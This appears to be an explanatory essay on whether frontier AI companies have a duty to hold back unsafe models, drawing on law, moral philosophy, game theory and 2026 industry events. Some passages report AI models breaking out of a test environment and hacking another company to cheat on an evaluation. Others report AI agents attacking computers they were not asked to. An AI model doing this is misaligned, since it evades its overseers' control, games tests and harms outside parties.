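# The duty of AI companies not to build or release unsafe systems

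## What a duty to hold back would mean, and to whom it would be owed

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. These companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The debate is about what the companies owe to others when a test finds such abilities. A duty to refrain is an obligation not to train, use or release a system while its risks are unacceptable. A risk is unacceptable when the chance of severe harm exceeds a limit set by a company, a law or the affected public. Lawyers, philosophers, officials and the companies disagree about whether AI companies have such a duty and whether anything could make it binding.

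Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to release a finished model. In a few of several hundred test runs, the model gave a tester with no training in biology usable help towards growing a dangerous virus. The safety team wants six more weeks to find out whether the result is a fluke of the test, but a rival will release a comparable model on Monday.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, described this pressure to TIME in 2024. He said a company gains a clear economic advantage from time in the market with the best model, but the longer its researchers can test a model after training, the more confident they can be that launching it is safe. Israel called these considerations "at least theoretically in tension", and the imagined board faces that tension in practice.

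### Where a company can hold back

A company can hold back at four points: training, internal use, limited release and general release. This model has already been trained, so only the last three remain open to the board. The decision whether to train always rests on forecasts, since nobody can test a model that does not exist, but not training is the only choice that leaves nothing to steal or misuse. Internal use begins when staff put the finished model to work on the company's own code and research. In a limited release, the company gives access to selected outsiders, perhaps a government testing body or a few large customers. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy and the company cannot take it back.

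Public argument tends to focus on release because it puts a model into the most hands and because outsiders can see it happen, which they usually cannot with a training run. But a duty that covered only release would not reduce the risks of training and internal use. A thief can copy a trained model whether or not the company sells it. A model can also do damage from inside the company. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. A rule about who may buy access would not have prevented this, because it happened during a test.

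Internal use also matters because companies use their models to build the next ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the papers that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. By his account, the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, the commercial pressure is at least as strong before release as at release. A company under a release-only duty could satisfy it by keeping its most dangerous model off the market, and still use that model to make a more dangerous one.

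### Four kinds of duty

People who think the board must wait may have quite different duties in mind, and proving that one of these duties exists does little to show that the others do.

A moral duty does not depend on a written document. If it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, then the company owes restraint to everyone it exposes, customers or not, in every country. No court enforces this duty, so the only enforcement comes from conscience, reputation and staff who leave. Jan Leike, who quit a senior safety post at OpenAI in 2024 and then went to Anthropic, said in a parting statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had a lot more to do.

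A promise commits a company only to what it says, and only to the people it was made to. Most frontier companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These policies are addressed to the public at large, and the company can usually rewrite its own. A promise is harder to abandon when it is made to someone with the power to enforce it. To restructure in 2025, OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the states' chief legal officers. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the resulting agreements included safety commitments, among them a veto over new model releases for the nonprofit that controls the company. The two officials can insist on those commitments in a way that someone who has only read a policy on a company's website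 cannot.

Directors owe their duties under company law to the corporation and its shareholders. Shareholders can enforce those duties through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf against its own directors. The people whom a dangerous model might hurt cannot bring such a suit. So the imagined board answers in court, if at all, to shareholders, who mostly stand to gain from a launch on Monday, though a disastrous launch would ruin them too.

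Under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, a company generally owes reasonable care to people it can foresee harming, even if they have never dealt with it. Those people can sue, but normally only after they are injured. A statute can require tests or forbid a release, and a public agency can enforce it with fines or orders before anyone is hurt. Of all these duties, only a statutory one can both protect strangers and stop a release in advance, and it exists only where a legislature has enacted it.

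### Fiduciaries and stewards

OpenAI seemed to promise more than any of this when it wrote in its charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also committed to using any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) for the benefit of all.

A fiduciary holds power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person. The textbook case is a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. The duty of loyalty forbids the trustee to profit at the child's expense or use the child's money to benefit anyone else. The duty of care requires the trustee to be attentive and competent, for instance by reading the accounts before signing them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, lists good faith and candour alongside these two duties.

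On the account that Lange draws from legal scholarship, power over someone becomes a fiduciary relationship when the party holding it undertakes, in words or by conduct, to act in the other's interest, and the other reasonably relies on that undertaking. Power alone is not enough, since employers have a great deal of power over their employees but are not their fiduciaries. Trustees give the undertaking by accepting the role. In less settled relationships, whether someone has given one depends on how the parties have actually dealt with each other. Lange notes a rival theory, on which fiduciary duties are just the contract terms that the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. Like the first account, it applies only where there are parties to a relationship.

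Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, compares OpenAI's phrase with the standard set in an American case, Meinhard v. Salmon. Meinhard and Salmon, two New Yorkers, shared a venture in a leased property. Near the end of the lease, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. The court found that he had breached his fiduciary duty. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that such a duty demands "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", meaning very strict conduct. Latsonas doubts that a duty as broad as one to humanity could constrain anyone so strictly.

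Most of the case for a duty of loyalty fails if humanity takes Meinhard's place. The public never entrusted OpenAI with anything, and few people have relied on its charter, which most have never heard of. Loyalty also presupposes a beneficiary with reasonably consistent interests, and humanity's interests conflict on the question before the imagined board. Releasing the model on Monday would serve a patient whose disease it might help to cure, but harm a person who would die in the resulting epidemic.

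Still, the phrase "fiduciary to humanity" has some legal meaning. Charity law has long let a public official act for beneficiaries who are too numerous and indefinite to sue. Latsonas traces the attorney general's role to an old English rule that the Crown oversees the public interest. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its founding certificate made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to research on safe AI. That is a kind of undertaking, and Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue over it. This is the best legal basis for the phrase, but it depends on OpenAI's history as a charity, which Google and Meta don't share.

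Lange defends a narrower claim: that a developer can become a fiduciary to its users. Someone who consults an AI assistant for months and confides in it depends on a company that designed the assistant to invite trust and can change it at will. This duty would at least be owed to identifiable people. But the argument does not establish a duty to hold back unsafe systems. A company can serve its users faithfully with a model that endangers people who have never used it, and loyalty to those users would, if anything, favour releasing the model. If the company keeps a model for its own staff, there are no outside users to whom it could owe loyalty.

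Stewardship fits the situation better. A steward is responsible for something dangerous or valuable on behalf of people who did not choose the steward. The owner of a dam owes something to the villagers below it because the owner controls the water, even though they never asked for the dam or agreed to it. An AI company's relation to the public looks much more like this than like a trustee's relation to a child. But stewardship is a moral idea with no fixed legal content. It explains why strangers have a claim on the company, but it doesn't give them anyone to sue or a standard to sue under. Tort law and statutes supply some of what is missing.

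### The companies' legal forms and owners

The legal form of a company determines what its directors may put ahead of profit, and its owners determine who the directors are.

An ordinary corporation belongs to its shareholders, and its directors run it for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. They may still spend money on safety, and under the business judgment rule courts seldom second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. A nonprofit has no owners, and although it may earn money, it may not distribute it to private persons and must spend it on its stated purpose. Donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to make it do so, which leaves most of the enforcement to attorneys general.

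A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share-sale filing that Mowshowitz read, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It is unclear how strictly a PBC is bound to its purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", but Israel, speaking about the same Delaware form, called it "a flexibility, not a mandate" and knew of no way for the public to sue over the mission. Israel's reading seems more accurate for now because, as Latsonas points out, Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires.

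A company can also give up benefit corporation status. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and quietly gave up the status in May 2024. xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation in November 2024 and again in May 2025.

| Company | Legal form | Who controls it | Date of information on control |
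|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can replace the directors | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | A trust that elects most directors; the seven co-founders, who will hold 50.1% of most other votes once the share sale is complete | October 2026 |
| Google | Limited liability company owned by Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet shares with extra votes | 2025 |
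| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | 2025 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Elon Musk, with more than 82% of the votes | August 2026 |

In most of these rows, control of the company does not match ownership of its shares. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the Foundation alone appoints the board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special class of stock would preserve that power even if the Foundation sold its whole stake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), published in December, described the nonprofit as still in control. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers one of them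 to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares this design to the arrangements at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and sold shares to the public in June. Musk held 48.4% of the stock at the end of that month, as reported in The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). Under the terms in SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), one class of shares elects most of the board, and Musk holds a majority of that class. This arrangement may not last, since SpaceX was evaluating a combination with the carmaker Tesla, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the quarter to September.

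As the table shows, outside shareholders cannot vote Musk or Zuckerberg out, whether for holding a model back or for releasing one. This weakens the excuse, which executives sometimes suggest, that investors would never accept a costly delay. At each of those two companies, a duty to hold back would in practice fall on one person, and no body inside the company can put a public purpose before that person's wishes.

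There are three main positions on what the imagined board should do before Monday. The first is that the company must hold the model back whatever its rivals do, because their recklessness does not excuse its own. The second is that the company is obliged to hold back only if its rivals do so too or are made to, since a company that stops alone may lose its place without much reducing the danger. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as taking this position on most of a plan for "Pacing the Frontier". The third is that governments, not companies, must set the limit. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued this in 2024, after they had voted as OpenAI directors to dismiss Altman and had seen him return within days.

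## The case that a company must hold back even if its rivals do not

Some people think the board should keep its model off the market on Monday even if it is certain that the rival will launch. Their reasoning starts from the people who might die in an epidemic that the model helped to cause. Most of them will never use the model, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. In steps, the argument is:

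1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on people who have not consented to it owes them a justification.
2. The profit that the company expects to make is not a justification.
3. A benefit to other people is a justification only if it is large and fairly shared, and only if there is no safer way to obtain it.
4. When a risk is above the limit, no benefit on offer meets those conditions.
5. So a company that cannot bring the risk below the limit must not proceed.

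A company's duty not to build or release unsafe systems does not depend on what its rivals do. If two factories poison the same river, each wrongs the people downstream, and neither is excused because the other does it too.

A demand that companies justify the risks they impose on strangers still allows everyday risks such as driving. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking their permission. This is tolerable because the risk to any one pedestrian from any one driver is tiny, nearly everyone gains from having roads, and most people who face the risk also impose it on others. Drivers also obey public rules and carry insurance. A great many people benefit from AI too, but a handful of frontier companies create the risk, the people exposed to it impose no comparable risk in return, and no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic.

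Few people would openly defend profit as a reason to endanger strangers. If a company argues that its profits pay for safety research, it is appealing to a benefit for other people, and that benefit has to meet the stricter conditions.

Suppose the model could help to find a new drug. If the board waits six weeks and the alarming result proves to be a fluke, patients can still get the drug, so launching on Monday gains them only six weeks of benefit. Some patients may die in those six weeks, so the delay does real harm, but much less than never releasing the model would. The board's choice becomes much harder if the tests confirm the danger and nobody can fix it, because holding the model back would then mean losing its whole benefit.

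The weakest step in the argument is the inference that no benefit justifies a risk above the limit. If a company sets its limit based only on the danger, a great enough benefit could still justify exceeding it. The argument works only if the limit already takes the benefits into account.

### Jonas on gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that no benefit was great enough to justify the very worst risks. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, is about technology's threat to the natural world and to human nature. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that all earlier ethics had assumed that human action had a narrow range. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, and Jonas thought that our power to act had outgrown our ability to predict the consequences.

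Jonas concluded that people must act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Bertrand Guillaume traces this formula to Jonas's philosophy of biology in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019). Jonas also wrote that humanity's existence must never "be made a stake in the hazards of action", a line quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books. He did not oppose progress, but he rejected the assumption that people must improve the human condition regardless of the consequences.

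Jonas called his method for applying this rule a "heuristics of fear". When forecasts differ, people should heed the forecast of catastrophe and imagine the catastrophe vividly enough to be moved by it. If the safety team is evenly split on whether the virus result is real or a fluke, the board should act as if it is real.

Guillaume points out that Jonas's position is stricter than the precautionary principle in environmental law. That principle lets officials act before they have proof, but they are supposed to adjust their measures as the science improves. Jonas expected the uncertainty to remain, so for him the mere possibility of the worst outcome was enough reason to hold back.

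Relying on mere possibility is a problem because a board can imagine a catastrophe whichever choice it makes. It may wait because it fears an engineered virus, or stay in front because it fears what a reckless rival might build. Jonas can answer part of this objection, because his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, and most disasters are not that large. But people who want careful companies at the frontier often believe that humanity's survival depends on it, and Jonas's rule gives no way to choose between two threats of that size without estimating how likely each one is.

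Jonas's basis for the duty is also disputed. He derived it from a purpose he found in living nature, and Guillaume doubts that he ever established the metaphysics this requires. Critics have called Jonas an eco-authoritarian because he wondered whether only a well-meaning tyranny or a "noble lie" could make people restrain themselves. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reads those passages as warnings, meant to make people change course while they still had a choice.

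A more modest part of Jonas's view survives these objections. His model of responsibility was a parent, who owes care to a child because the child depends on the parent, not because they made an agreement. The dam owner has a duty as a steward for the same reason.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

The most common defence of going ahead is that holding back achieves nothing, because a less careful company will build the same thing. Philosophers debated this defence in the 1970s with weapons scientists in mind.

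Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

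If only outcomes matter, George should obviously accept, since his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He held that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, rather than what others do. If only outcomes matter, George is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, which Williams called negative responsibility. George must also drop his opposition to these weapons whenever doing so would lead to a better outcome, even if that opposition is part of what his life is about. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

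Williams did not think that refusing to do harm oneself always takes priority. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers that if Jim shoots one captive himself, the other nineteen will go free. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it.

A company that stays in the race for the sake of safety is in a position closer to George's than to Jim's. Its executives might see themselves as Jim, with many lives depending on their willingness to do something distasteful. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the captives are begging him to accept. The company can only guess what its rivals will do, and the public has not begged it to build anything. It also lacks George's reason for taking the job, which was that he needed the salary to support his children.

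Integrity in Williams's sense gives an engineer a reason to refuse a job at a frontier company, but it is hard to apply to the company itself, which has no life for a conviction to shape. The idea that each party answers for its own acts does apply to companies. If the board holds back and the rival launches anyway, the launch is the rival's doing. Williams remarked that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying.

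Still, people who die in an epidemic are no better off because a different company caused it. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) considers the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work if he refused. Glover noted that the same excuse would cover a hired killer, since somebody can always be found to take the job. But he thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to answer the excuse by examining those consequences more closely.

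Glover found several effects of the choice that the scientist leaves out. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have done. Accepting makes weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle makes it a little less so. Refusing also leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can build on one another in what Glover called spirals. For example, when a few people sell a currency, others may lose confidence and sell too, until the price collapses.

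These effects are larger for a famous company than for an unknown chemist. Glover observed that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, whereas most people attract little notice. If a leading AI company announced that its new model was too dangerous to sell, legislators and the staff of every rival would hear about it.

Glover also explained why a contribution too small to notice can still count. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet all hundred lunches are gone. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it.

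Small contributions to the pace of AI development add up. Five companies might each speed it up by an amount that nobody notices and together take years off the time available to prepare. The harm from releasing a dangerous ability does not always add up in this way. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help with creating a virus, a second release may add very little harm.

Glover admitted that it is sometimes a good excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, such as for an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of another job. He had little patience for refusing just to stay personally blameless, because the refusal may harm other people. On his view, whether a company should hold back depends on whether its taking part makes the world safer.

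The answer also matters to the argument from imposed risk. If a company makes strangers safer by staying in the race, it benefits the people it endangers, and that benefit might be the justification it owes them.

### Total risk with and without the company

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over the next few years a disaster could come from the company or, independently, from its rivals. If the company stops, its staff and customers move to the rivals, which then have a 12% chance of causing a disaster. If it continues, it has a 2% chance of causing one itself, but the rivals' chance falls to 9% because they are smaller and copy some of its safety methods.

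The chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.98 × 0.91, or about 89.2%. So the total risk is 10.8% if the company continues and 12% if it stops, and on these numbers it should continue. Fairly small changes reverse the answer:

| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Company's own risk | Rivals' risk if it continues | Total risk if it continues | Total risk if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals shrink and copy its safety methods | 2% | 9% | 10.8% | 12% |
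| The same, but its presence also makes rivals cut their testing | 2% | 12% | 13.8% | 12% |
| The company is less careful than it believes | 4% | 9% | 12.6% | 12% |
| The company has a long lead, so stopping gains time | 2% | 9% | 10.8% | 10% |

To justify continuing, the company must reduce the risk from its rivals by roughly as much as it adds. With its own risk at 2%, it must bring theirs down from 12% to about 10.2% to break even. Safer conduct counts in its favour, but speeding up the race can cancel the gain.

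A company that is a year ahead of its rivals can hold back and give everyone an extra year to improve tests and defences. The imagined board has a weaker case for waiting, because its rival will launch on Monday.

The answers in the table differ by a point or two, and nobody can estimate any of the inputs that precisely. The company making the estimates also profits if they favor continuing.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar question with no profit at stake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that in 1939 Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project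 after coming to believe that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat.

### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat acted on his own judgment when other scientists could have made the same disclosure, and Bostrom and colleagues argue that such situations have a built-in bias towards acting. Suppose that five companies each have a model that is too harmful to release, and that each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. With ten companies it would be about 65%. In general, if N companies each have an independent chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

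This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every company cares only about the common good. The average of the companies' estimates may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic company decides what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate. A company that is more optimistic than its peers should likewise ask how good a release is likely to be, given that every other company that could have gone ahead with it chose not to. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple model. The true value of an action varies around zero with a standard deviation of one, and each party's estimate of it has random errors of the same size. If only one party can act, it should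 do so whenever its estimate is above zero. If two can act, each should do so only when its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1.

No company can measure the value of a release on such a scale, but the paper also suggests a simpler rule, under which a company acts only if it thinks a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. Its board could ask whether most of its rivals' safety teams, given the same test results, would wait.

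A company that asks only its peers will hear from too few sceptics, though. The paper points out that some people lack the ability to act because they thought the action was a bad idea and never developed the means. Anyone who declined to build frontier AI because it seemed too dangerous has no frontier company, and so would not be asked.

The 41% figure depends on the companies making their mistakes independently. In practice they use similar methods and may all miss the same danger. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance of any release would fall to 10%, but all five would release together.

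The curse also applies less strongly to a company that is following others. The imagined board would not be the only one launching, and its rival's decision to launch is some evidence that launching is acceptable, though weak evidence if the rival never ran the same virus test. The curse applies most strongly to a company about to release something that its peers could release but have chosen not to.

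One objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends the claim in its title. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may simply be more memorable than failures. They add that acting alone may have helped in societies where people were too deferential, by offsetting that bias. Companies competing to launch products have no obvious bias towards waiting that needs offsetting.

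### The biologists who stopped

Biologists once held back potentially dangerous research without a law to make them. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the safety concerns together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference in California broadly agreed on guidelines for the research.

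The biologists had several advantages over AI companies. Most of them worked at universities on public grants, so by waiting they risked losing credit for a discovery but not customers. Genentech, usually counted as the first company built on the technique, did not open until 1976. The wait lasted less than a year and ended with practical precautions they could adopt, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. AI companies have no equally reliable way to contain a model once outsiders are using it, and nobody knows how long it would take to find one.

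Asilomar is good evidence that developers can restrain themselves for a few months, but the biologists stopped together, so it is little help in deciding whether one laboratory should have stopped if the others had carried on.

### Critics of building at the frontier

Much of the current criticism concerns Anthropic. Its leaders warn of catastrophe while building some of the most capable models, and it has dropped an earlier commitment to pause on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the dangers in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" and called for voluntary measures by companies and narrowly targeted laws. He wrote that pessimists who think AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague conceptual argument for definitive proof.

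In a reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Harlan Stewart accused the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks it is a developer's responsibility "to demonstrate that your R&D project will not destroy the world". He complained that companies instead ask for definitive proof of disaster before they will change course. By his standard, a company that cannot show this should not be building at the frontier, even if it sincerely cares about safety.

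If people who impose risks owe a justification to those they endanger, Stewart is right about who bears the burden of proof. But nobody can prove that a project will not destroy the world, so it is fairer to ask for good evidence that the risk is below the limit. Even that is hard to provide, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule out other dangers.

Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for affirming a "commitment to racing" on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. He says he broadly agrees on this with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. But Mowshowitz considers the open letter that asked for a pause in AI development a mistake.

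### What a company gives up by stopping

The strongest reply to all these critics is that a company that stops loses its influence as well as its revenue. Amodei writes in his essay that other companies have adopted aspects of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. If so, Anthropic has changed how its rivals train their models, and they might have paid less attention to a company without a competitive product. Supporters of staying at the frontier hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. A company at the frontier can also study the newest models directly and tell lawmakers what it finds. And if it stops, patients and other users lose whatever benefits its models would have brought.

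This reply is weak against a six-week delay, since the imagined board's company would lose some sales but would be unlikely to lose its place in the industry. It is much stronger against a duty that applies every time. A company that keeps holding back while its rivals launch will lose customers and researchers with each delay. Eventually it will have no model that anyone wants to use, and its refusals will protect nobody, because the companies still building will be those that never accepted the duty.

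## The case that restraint must be shared to be worth its cost

If a company would lose its influence by stopping alone, it might protect more people by continuing to compete while working for a slowdown that also covers its rivals. Under this approach, called conditional restraint, the company holds back only if its rivals do too, whether by choice or because someone makes them. Dario Amodei defended a version of it in two essays in autumn 2026.

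### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" then, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, so researchers had little to learn from them about controlling systems that could. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

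By September 2026 two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. There had also been several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage so far was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

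Outside evaluators have since supported part of the claim about speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied Anthropic's research from the inside that autumn. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger. By "pacing" he does not mean halting training. He means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. His plan has three steps:

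1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

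In September, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but it made the limits on speed depend on other companies and governments. It later delayed its next model as well. Still, the September commitment that bound Anthropic alone only required it to let outsiders observe its work, which is much weaker than a commitment to restraint.

According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. An agreement to slow AI development as a whole would be the hardest. He argues that countries would each give up little strategic advantage under a speed limit, and he compares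 it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 with five principles for legislation. But he also says the size of the risks depends partly on a developer's willingness to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". His condition therefore seems to apply more to the overall pace of development than to a particular model that has just failed a test. The imagined board, having seen an alarming virus result, could not easily use his essays to justify launching on Monday.

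### Who agreed with him

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. He added that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that the tradeoff was worth it. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

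Their staff had acted first, in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

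Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The petition is good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown, since they asked only for the ability to slow down later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called this soft-pedalling. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization, and that a bridge whose safety was disputed in this way would be closed at once.

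The petition also weakens Amodei's account of 2023. Alignment researchers might have gained little from a pause then, but governments could have used the time to start building the tools the signers found missing three years later.

### The race to the top

Amodei counts on the race to the top as well as on agreements, and his main example of it is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

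Most of the evidence for this is Amodei's own recollection, but Altman's quick promise to match the evaluator commitment fits the pattern. That promise did not require OpenAI to give up any sales, though, whereas a company that delays a release loses customers to its rivals, who then have less reason to copy it. The race to the top is more likely to spread cheap and visible practices than expensive ones, and holding back a finished model is among the most expensive.

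Amodei also admits that a leading company, while better able to raise other companies' standards, speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has at times given up revenue or part of its lead. But whether the strategy reduces total risk depends on the same uncertain estimates as any other argument for staying in the race.

### When holding back alone is a losing move

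Game theory has a standard model of the competitive pressure the petitioners complain about. Suppose two equal companies are each deciding whether to go ahead with a risky new model, in a market worth 10 points. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one goes ahead, it gets 9 points and the other gets 1. A disaster would hurt both companies, so the first to go ahead exposes each of them to 3 points of expected harm. If the second follows, each faces only 1 more point, because the dangerous ability already exists.

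| Version of the game (all numbers invented) | Both hold back | Only this company goes ahead | Only its rival goes ahead | Both go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fear of disaster | 5 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Strong fear: the first to go ahead costs each company 6 | 5 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Mild fear, but each company soon detects the other's move and follows | 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The numbers in the table are the points one company receives. When fear is mild, a company does better by going ahead whatever its rival does: it gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival goes ahead. The rival reasons the same way, so both go ahead and get 1 each, though each would have got 5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a company that is certain its rival will hold back gains by going ahead.

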